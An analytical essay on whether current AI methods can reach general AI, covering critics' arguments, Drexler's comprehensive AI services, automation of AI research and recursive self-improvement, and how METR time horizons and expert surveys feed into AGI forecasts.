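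The other objection comes from physics. The brain is a physical system. According to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system. So a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, don't claim that the mind is anything non-physical. They give three answers:

- The principle is a conjecture that nobody has proved.
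- A simulation would need the brain's exact equations and starting state, for roughly 10^26 particles and everything around them, and nobody could obtain these.
- Even a perfect simulation would follow only one possible path of one brain, and wouldn't predict an open environment.

The second answer is convincing against anyone who plans to copy a brain particle by particle, but hardly any AI developer does. The third misses the point because a general AI only has to cope about as well as a person, not predict everything around it. A working simulation of one person would cope that well.

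They also write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. If so, a physical system can cope with an unpredictable world without a complete mathematical model of it. To rule out machines, they must also assume that nobody could make such a system without first having an adequate model of human intelligence. Evolution made one without any model. They would answer that a trained network is itself an implicit model, with the same limits as an explicit one. The disagreement is then about whether an incomplete model can be good enough. People's understanding of the world is very incomplete, so it is hard to see why a machine's would have to be complete.

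In the new edition of their book, they add that much practical skill is unconscious and that nobody could supply training data for it. But Waymo's system learned to drive without anyone having to put the skill into words.

Landgrebe and Smith also criticize the evidence from benchmarks. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored close to 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting the scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that those solutions were in their training data. On a new version that used private code, leading models at first scored about 23%, though Landgrebe and Smith note that its tasks were also longer and harder.

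Leaked solutions make scores too high, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which makes scores too low. The audit therefore only partly supports the critics' case. They concede that bad benchmarks can't show that general AI is impossible.

These critics predict that machines will fail if evaluators keep writing new tests that developers can't prepare for, because, they argue, machines can't cope with sequences of tokens that weren't in their training. Taken literally, that claim is already false, since most long sentences are new and LLMs handle them well. A more generous reading is that scores should stay low on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The first results on ARC-AGI-3 fitted that prediction and the later ones didn't, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

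### How earlier claims have fared

Several people named limits early enough for us to check them. The last column gives the position in October 2026.

| Year | Claimed limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Dreyfus: digital computers can't translate natural language or recognise distorted patterns | Failed in the 2010s |
| 1998 | Marcus: neural networks go wrong outside the cases they trained on | Still holds, but much less often |
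| 2021 | Mitchell: deep-learning systems often can't transfer what they learned to new tasks | Partly failed; transfer is real but uneven |
| 2021 | Landgrebe and Smith: AI models can't follow the shifting contexts and intentions of a dialogue | Hard to defend for ordinary conversation |
| 2022 | LeCun: a model trained on text will never learn that an object moves with the table under it | Failed within a year |
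| 2022 | Marcus: scaling won't solve the core problems of deep learning | Scores rose a great deal; unreliability remains |
| 2025 | Sutton: LLMs don't learn from experience while people are using them | Holds for weights, which developers still freeze after training |
| 2025 | Sutskever: present methods will peter out | Too early to tell |

Claims that machines would never do a particular task have a poor record, while claims about how systems learn or how reliable they are have held up better. Part of the reason is that the latter are vaguer, and a system can still be called "unreliable" after almost any amount of progress. Two of them are also only a year old, so there has been little time to test them.

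Dreyfus died in 2017, before LLMs became widely known. The surviving critics have mostly kept their positions. LeCun is building world models at AMI Labs, and in 2026 he supported the proposal to replace AGI with adaptable intelligence. Sutskever forecast that a human-like learner would arrive between 2030 and 2045, counted from the date of the interview. In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith were still just as sure that this will never happen.

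## General ability from combined systems, or from AI that does AI research

Sutton, LeCun and Marcus all ask whether a single system can become general. But narrow AI systems might be general as a group, just as the people in a city can together do almost everything humans know how to do, though each can do only a small part. Even if narrow systems never combine into a general one, they might help researchers find a method that produces one.

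### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from how people make AI systems. Researchers pick a problem, define a range of possible solutions, write down an objective, and run an optimisation method to find a solution that scores well. Drexler calls the resulting system a service. Sotala (2020) explains that a service delivers bounded results on some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translation program would count as a service, even though it would need to know a great deal of history and science.

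Developing a service also involves tasks, so AI can take over more and more of it. Drexler expected this to lead to services that develop new services. Suppose a museum wants a program that dates old photographs, and none exists. A development service would find out what the museum needs, collect photographs with known dates, train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. Later it might do the same for a fishery that wants to count salmon. Neither program could do the other's job, but the development service and its programs could together do any task the service could build a program for.

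Drexler called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that the "C" in CAIS serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI. General AI has to do, or learn to do, almost everything people can. In his model, the services do the tasks and the development process does the learning, whereas a person's brain does both.

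The economist Robin Hanson saw progress similarly. In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued that people became powerful by accumulating and sharing many tools and much knowledge. He expected AI to improve the same way, through modest advances by many teams, and doubted that one deep insight into intelligence would account for most of the progress. On this view, a chess program adds a little to the large stock of tools and knowledge.

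Some evidence supports him. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might come after human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. They attribute this largely to many small changes that add up, and much less to breakthroughs like the transformer. But these changes mostly reduced the computation needed to train existing kinds of network, so they don't show whether a large enough collection of tools would be general.

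### One task, four parts

Of the AI systems that many people use, current agents are the closest to Drexler's services. An agent is an LLM inside a program that carries out the actions the LLM specifies, such as a web search, and returns the results. Suppose a builder wants to pave a 2-by-20-foot path with 1-by-2-foot slabs. She asks an agent how many different layouts are possible and wants to be certain of the answer.

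1. The LLM recognises a counting problem and writes a short program that tries every layout on short paths.
2. A code runner executes the program and returns 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 layouts for paths from 1 to 6 feet long.
3. The LLM notices that each number is the sum of the two before it and searches the web for the pattern. The search engine returns pages about the Fibonacci numbers.
4. The LLM writes a proof in Lean. Every path ends either in one slab laid across it, which leaves a path 1 foot shorter to pave, or in two slabs laid lengthwise side by side, which leave a path 2 feet shorter.
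5. The proof checker rejects the draft because it doesn't cover the shortest paths. The LLM adds them, and the proof passes.
6. The code runner continues the series to 20 feet, and the LLM tells the builder that there are 10,946 layouts.

The tools supply what the LLM lacks. The code runner does arithmetic reliably, the search engine finds pages that weren't in the training text, and the proof checker rejects a proof with a gap, however convincing it sounds. But the system's breadth comes from the LLM. If the builder next wants to complain to the quarry about cracked slabs, the code runner and the proof checker are useless, and the LLM does nearly all the work.

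The code runner is a slightly awkward case because it can carry out any computation somebody can write down. Computers have been general in that sense since the 1940s, but until recently they needed a person to turn a builder's question into a program.

A narrow tool can still add a lot of ability. Suppose the LLM gets a certain proof right in 30% of attempts and can't tell which ones. If it can run each attempt through a checker, ten independent attempts give it a 97% chance of a correct proof (1 − 0.7^10). Real attempts aren't independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but the combination works on hard problems. Genewein and colleagues include in their list of recent results hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI produced with AI in a single batch, many of them with Lean proofs.

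Ordinary software can also make up for missing memory. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, a forum post by an entrant in an essay competition, argued that a network with frozen weights can't carry out a multi-step plan because it can't keep track of which steps it has completed. Agents avoid this problem by keeping a written record that the LLM reads at each step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people 12 hours.

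### Whether the coordinator has to be general

The same forum post includes a bet that, given equal data and computing power, a thousand different narrow networks will beat one AGI at any real business or military objective. That may be true once somebody has divided the objective into a thousand suitable parts. In the paving example, the LLM divided the task, chose the tools and judged the results. If only a general system can do this for every kind of task, then combining narrow systems does not remove the need for a general one.

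One reply is that a coordinator needs breadth but not much depth. A hospital receptionist can send a patient with chest pains to a cardiologist without being able to treat him. Similarly, an LLM that is mediocre at everything might be able to run a very capable collection of specialist systems. But a coordinator also has to notice when a problem doesn't fit any specialist, because a specialist's skill won't help with the wrong problem. LLMs are least reliable in these unfamiliar cases.

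Drexler could also reply that coordination is a collection of tasks like any other, with people setting the goals. This works for routine jobs. A travel website, for example, combines flights, hotels and payments by following fixed rules, without needing to understand travel. For open-ended work, though, a person would have to do whatever coordinating the services couldn't. People and services together might achieve a lot, but the machines alone would not be general AI.

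The development service could find plenty of dated photographs for the museum, but not thousands of examples of how to run one particular small charity. If it learns as slowly as Sutskever and Sutton say current systems do, it can build services only where data is plentiful, and combining systems doesn't change that.

The objection seems right about open-ended work, but it doesn't show that narrow AI contributes nothing. A coordinator that would fail alone may succeed with a proof checker and a code runner, both built for narrow purposes.

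### How much faster research could go

AI research is a small part of what people do, and much of it consists of programming and running experiments, which LLMs do well. A system that could do only AI research would not be general AI, but it could help people build general AI sooner. Drexler argued in 2019 that automating research was the most direct path to very rapid progress in AI, and that it didn't require an AGI agent.

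The gain depends mostly on the work AI can't speed up. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent programming and running experiments and 20 spent deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the programming and experiments ten times faster, they take 8 days instead of 80. The whole project then takes 28 days, about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole project goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster, which here is 1/(0.2 + 0.08).

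| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share goes ten times faster | Overall gain if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. In the 28-day project, deciding and judging now take 20 days, or 71% of the time, so making AI even faster at programming would help very little. At Anthropic, human review has already become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

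### What the companies measure

The best-known figure is Anthropic's finding that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of their value.

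It also surveyed 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as without AI. People are poor judges of how much AI increases their output. METR (2026), an institute that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the survey. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that research could accelerate substantially well before AI automated all of it.

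In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working without human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading, or AL4, means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large portions of the work under close direction. None was at AL5.

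The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. The rise from February to August is probably real, but Anthropic sells Claude and used it to judge Claude's own contribution, so an outside rater might well put the level lower.

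The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did that share instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times faster. The true gain could be larger, because AI helps with most of the remaining work too.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That figure counts the time agents ran, whether or not they achieved anything. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once.

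### Research with and without a score

Anthropic's most impressive results come from research where progress can be measured by a score. When Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

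Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and a METR test shows how much this can matter. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models the code as it stood after the 78th record, when people had already found most of the savings. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours for each further 1% improvement, and most of that time goes to ideas that fail.

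Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Many people in the field think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements. If so, an agent that makes a lot of progress on a new problem may add almost nothing to one that others have already worked on.

Agents have also done a whole research project in AI safety, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

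Agents do worse when they have to choose their own goals. Anthropic finds that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still far behind them at choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how things had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for a model released five months earlier. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. The increase from 51% to 64% is some evidence of progress, but the 64% does not show that Claude has better judgement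 than the staff, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. People call this recursive self-improvement, although, as METR (2026) pointed out in a July note, some use the term for any such feedback and others only for AI that improves itself with no human help. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore ask a narrower question. Is the feedback strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating if the supply of researchers, chips and other outside inputs stops growing? In their model, it is if

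r × e × c > 1

- r is the return to research. It measures how fast algorithmic efficiency grows compared with research effort, where efficiency means how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level.
- e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch's capabilities index.
- c measures how many points the index gains as efficiency improves.

They set r at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate c at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition then requires e to exceed 1/6.5, which means each new point has to make research about 15% more productive.

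Nobody has measured e properly. For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold between the two models, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point added about 9%, because 1.09^16 is about 4. That is well short of 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

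But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had added 3% each and the last eight 15% each, productivity would still have grown nearly fourfold, and research would now be at the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their 9%. If inputs are growing faster, the threshold goes back up. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing spent on coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. The gap between 9% and 15% is therefore too uncertain to rely on, and METR concludes in its note on the work that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

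The index shows no sudden jump so far, since the 17-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra took just over a year and the earlier pace was about 15 points a year. This is only mildly reassuring. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease, that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones. It can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can also be fast while it is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips.

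### What research is waiting for

Even self-sustaining feedback might not lead to general AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and the feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could rapidly get better at tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and making code faster, while hardly improving at running a charity. Some of these improvements also can't go far. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

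They also describe how narrow progress could turn into broad progress. A system that only optimises algorithms might find one that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Sutskever and Sutton say current systems lack these abilities, so a narrow system would have supplied what was missing.

How likely that is depends on what general AI still requires. Anthropic argues that big ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it. If more of this work is enough to reach general AI, AI is already helping. If general AI needs an idea that nobody has had, faster engineering helps only with testing. A team that used to test 50 ideas a year could test 180 at 3.6 times the speed, which is valuable if the right idea is among them and a small experiment would reveal it. The extra speed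 is much less valuable if nobody proposes the idea, or if the idea works only in a very large training run, which needs chips that faster coding doesn't provide.

The tree-and-moon comparison leaves out the help that narrow AI can give to people building general AI. A good climber can help build a rocket's launch tower. That gets the rocket ready sooner if only the tower is holding it up, but not if nobody knows how to design the engine. At present, AI does much more of the work of carrying out research, which is like building the tower, than of deciding what to research, which is closer to designing the engine. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents produced, and its staff still decide which ideas to pursue.

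## What the answer does to forecasts of general AI

Nobody yet knows whether general AI requires a new idea, but a forecaster can still assign a probability to each possibility and work out what follows.

Let p be the probability that current methods suffice, meaning that companies could reach general AI by enlarging and steadily improving the kind of system they build now. Let a be the chance of general AI by a given year if current methods suffice, and b the chance if they don't. The forecast for that year is then

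p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a is 60% and b is 15% for 2035. Someone who puts p at 0.7 gets 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15%, or 46.5%. Someone who finds the tree-and-moon argument persuasive and puts p at 0.2 gets 24%. These inputs, and the others in the table, are illustrative.

| Year | a | b | Forecast if p = 0.7 | Forecast if p = 0.2 | Forecast if p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 3% | 18.4% | 7.4% | 3% |
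| 2035 | 60% | 15% | 46.5% | 24% | 15% |
| 2050 | 90% | 45% | 76.5% | 54% | 45% |

Accepting the argument roughly halves the forecast for 2035. Even someone who is certain that current methods will fail has to allow for people finding another one. The argument matters less for later dates, because people have more time to find one.

The three conclusions people draw from the tree-and-moon comparison affect the formula differently. The low-ceiling claim puts p close to zero. The no-evidence claim means only that narrow successes don't raise p, so someone who started at 0.5 stays there. The no-contribution claim lowers b, because it implies that today's work won't help anyone find the method that replaces it.

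### The chance of a new method

People argue about p far more than about b, although b decides the forecast for anyone who accepts the tree-and-moon argument. Counting past breakthroughs gives a rough estimate of b. *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* (2017), a blog post, argued that reaching general AI within about a hundred years would take a conceptual breakthrough, not just larger and slightly modified neural networks. Its examples of major advances were neural networks, which it dated to 1957, and backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. It dated backpropagation to 1986 but traced the idea to a 1974 thesis.

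That makes two major advances in the 60 years before the post, or one every 30 years. If such advances arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the nine years from 2026 to 2035 is 1 − e^(−9/30), or 26%. If only half of them would supply what general AI needs, the chance of at least one that does is 14%.

Two events are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and there are reasons to adjust the estimate in both directions. A breakthrough can take a long time to produce results; neural networks trained by backpropagation didn't win the big image-recognition contest until 2012. On the other hand, the field now has far more people, money and chips than it had in 1986, and AI does some of the research. But much of that money depends on investors' faith in LLMs. If LLMs disappointed them, funding could shrink, as it did after expert systems, just when researchers needed it to look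 for another approach.

So a low p doesn't have to mean a late date. Sutskever has little faith in present methods, yet he forecast general AI in 5 to 20 years. Roitblat also thinks general AI needs new inventions, but he considers them very hard to predict. That is a reason to be unsure about b, but not necessarily to make it small.

A forecaster also has to decide what counts as a current method. *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* listed new network designs as minor advances, and the transformer, one such design, appeared four months later. If a company now gave an LLM some way to keep learning after training, and general AI followed, some people would call this the current method with an addition, and others would call it the missing breakthrough. Two forecasters who both expected this to happen could therefore disagree completely about p.

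### Extending METR's line

The other common way to forecast is to extend a trend. The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR measures it in four steps:

1. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person.
2. It has the AI system attempt each task several times.
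3. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises.
4. It reads off the time at which the curve passes 50%.

The curve has roughly this form, where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and s sets how steeply success falls with each doubling of t:

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−s(log₂h − log₂t)))

An invented system with h = 120 minutes and s = 0.6 would succeed at 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That gap matters because few employers would accept a system that fails half the time. A system with an "hour-long horizon" may need only minutes, not an hour, to finish a task of that length.

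METR's 50% horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's update of January 2026, estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. In May the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

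METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a system succeeds 50% of the time, it needs some tasks that the system usually completes and some that it usually fails. When a system completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating task length to success. METR could therefore report "at least 16 hours" but not whether the true figure was 20 or 60.

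The next table shows what happens if someone ignores this problem and extends the line anyway, starting from 16 hours in March 2026.

| Doubling time | Horizon of a working month (167 hours) | Horizon of a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 196 days | Early 2028 | Late 2029 |

Errors in the starting point have little effect on the dates. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, but a 20% cut delays every date in the table by only a third of a doubling time. The dates depend much more on whether the trend continues.

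The tree-and-moon argument is an objection to assuming that the trend will continue. A climber who gains height at a steady rate can extend the line and predict when he will reach the moon. His measurements wouldn't show where the tree ends, just as the early scores of the imaginary methods A and B didn't show their ceilings. METR's trend line also measures performance on only one family of tasks. A horizon of a working year would mean that a system completes half the year-long tasks of the kind METR tests. It would take a further argument to show that running a charity is a task of that kind.

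Roitblat gives a reason why a measure of progress might mislead even when the goal seems close. A person trying to cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed has 62 squares to fill with 31 dominoes. After placing 30, they seem to be 97% finished, but the task is impossible because each domino covers one square of each colour and the missing corners were the same colour. Anyone who sees this can stop at once, but rearranging dominoes brings nobody closer to seeing it. Roitblat calls puzzles like this insight problems. He describes general intelligence itself as an ill-structured problem, with no fixed set of moves to choose from, so nobody can measure how much closer a step brings the goal.

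METR's trend line is still better evidence than the tree climber's. Long software projects require some of the abilities that critics say are missing, such as keeping track of a plan, noticing a mistake made days earlier and learning how an unfamiliar program works. If horizons reached a working year, it would be hard to argue that these systems can't learn on the job, at least in software. A longer horizon is therefore a good reason to raise p, but a much weaker reason to name a year for general AI.

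Growth could also slow without reaching a ceiling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms. Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for ever. If it levelled off, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and each tenfold increase would take about a year and a half. Genewein and colleagues think the trends could continue to the end of the decade, but consider it equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by then.

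### What the surveys asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, came closest to asking researchers about p. In its March 2025 report, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). The survey as a whole had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a company.

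Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as 76% of 475 researchers rejecting the scaling of LLMs, but the question was about current approaches in general. The article probably also overstates the sample, because people answered only the themes they chose. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on embodied AI, and 36% those for another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a third of the 475 answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would be about 120 people.

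The answers on reasoning suggest that many respondents thought symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic, were missing. Of those who answered on that theme, 61.8% estimated that such methods would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at human level. That might count against an LLM by itself, but it's less clear how it applies to an LLM that writes programs and sends its proofs to a checker.

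The 76% is also not a value of p. If these respondents meant a p of 0.15 on average and the rest meant 0.65, the average p would be 0.27, and with the earlier inputs the forecast for 2035 would be 27%. So headlines about a "dead end" are compatible with a substantial chance of general AI within ten years.

Survey forecasts of when general AI will arrive depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap is larger than most of the disagreements between optimists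 and sceptics that people use such surveys to settle.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the institute asked panellists how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To qualify, a system on sale must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

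The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave it an 80% chance and a date of 2047.

People often quote 2050 without the condition attached to it. Multiplying the medians, which is only approximate, gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds date is closer to 2057. The definition also varies somewhat, since a footnote to the same post describes the event as AI outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a harder standard than the 90th percentile.

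Such results are easy to misreport, as happened with an earlier question to the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would later choose each description as the best match. It then reported the predicted shares as probabilities. But someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 30% chance that everybody will. After a forum user raised the problem, the institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a later forum post, describes the mistake in full. The 2026 question on AGI avoids it because panellists give the probability of a single event, though that event is still a change in the panel's opinion.

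The AI Futures Project, a small group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an earlier milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group's original model used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute such a system would require. The group's forecasts had moved slightly earlier since its previous update.

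This forecast relies on extending a line, which is what the tree-and-moon argument objects to, but the objection is weaker here because METR's tasks and the milestone are both about software. The forecast doesn't assume that programming skill carries over to other work. That assumption enters later, if someone reasons from an automated coder to general AI.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that three forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, moved their forecast dates for AGI later during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026.

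### Why the dates differ so much

A forecast of an automated coder within a few years and the expert panel's forecast of AGI in 2050 could both be correct, because the panel's AGI must also excel at law, teaching and accounting. Suppose, again for illustration, that under a stricter definition *a* falls from 60% to 25% for 2035, and *b* falls from 15% to 5%.

| Definition of general AI | Forecast for 2035 if p = 0.7 | Forecast for 2035 if p = 0.2 |
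|---|---|---|
| Easier | 46.5% | 24% |
| Stricter | 19% | 9% |

Two people could agree about the pace of research in every respect except p and the definition, and one's forecast probability would be five times the other's. Someone who forecasts 19% may also be more optimistic about current methods than someone who forecasts 24%. An average of forecasts made under different definitions is not a forecast under any one of them.

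Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagree in another way, over whether METR's trend will continue. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030, which implies only one and a quarter more doublings in over three years. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037.

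So the typical expert expected the trend to continue for a few months and then flatten. Someone who believes in a low ceiling would make the same forecast, but the experts may just have been cautious about the more distant date. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours for the end of the year and was close to the experts' median.

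### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasting panels have mostly underestimated AI on benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on long-term risks. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) examined the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall and did much better than educated members of the public, but both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, AI reached gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

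More recently, in late 2025, the panel underestimated how quickly the best score would rise on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

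The test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved. A comment below the post points out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 added two to that total. The experts' forecasts were too low, but a gain of a few problems on one small test can't show by how many years, so it isn't good evidence of five years of progress in a few weeks.

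Not every group has erred in the same direction. An analysis of a tournament of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, found no evidence that the pooled forecasts were too high or too low. But the forecasts only narrowly beat chance, so the lack of evident bias is hardly a reason to trust them more.

The panels' misses show that forecasters underestimated how quickly developers could improve their systems. These misses don't refute a critic who expected systems to beat benchmarks while general ability stayed out of reach, so they don't justify moving every date for general AI earlier. The misses should raise p for anyone whose doubts rested on a prediction that models would soon stop improving, and much less for someone like Sutton, who objects to how the systems learn.

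The same distinction helps in reading older surveys. When AAAI published its survey results in March 2025, METR's 50% time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, was about an hour. No AI had officially reached gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and ARC-AGI-3 didn't exist. Later results don't automatically refute the respondents' reasons, so the survey shouldn't be discarded, but it can't be taken as a description of what researchers think in October 2026.

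An old survey can serve as a starting point. The average p in the illustration above was 0.27. If the results since the survey were twice as likely in a world where current methods suffice as in one where they don't, p rises to 0.43 and the forecast for 2035 rises from 27% to 34%. People will disagree about the factor of two, but they can argue about it directly.

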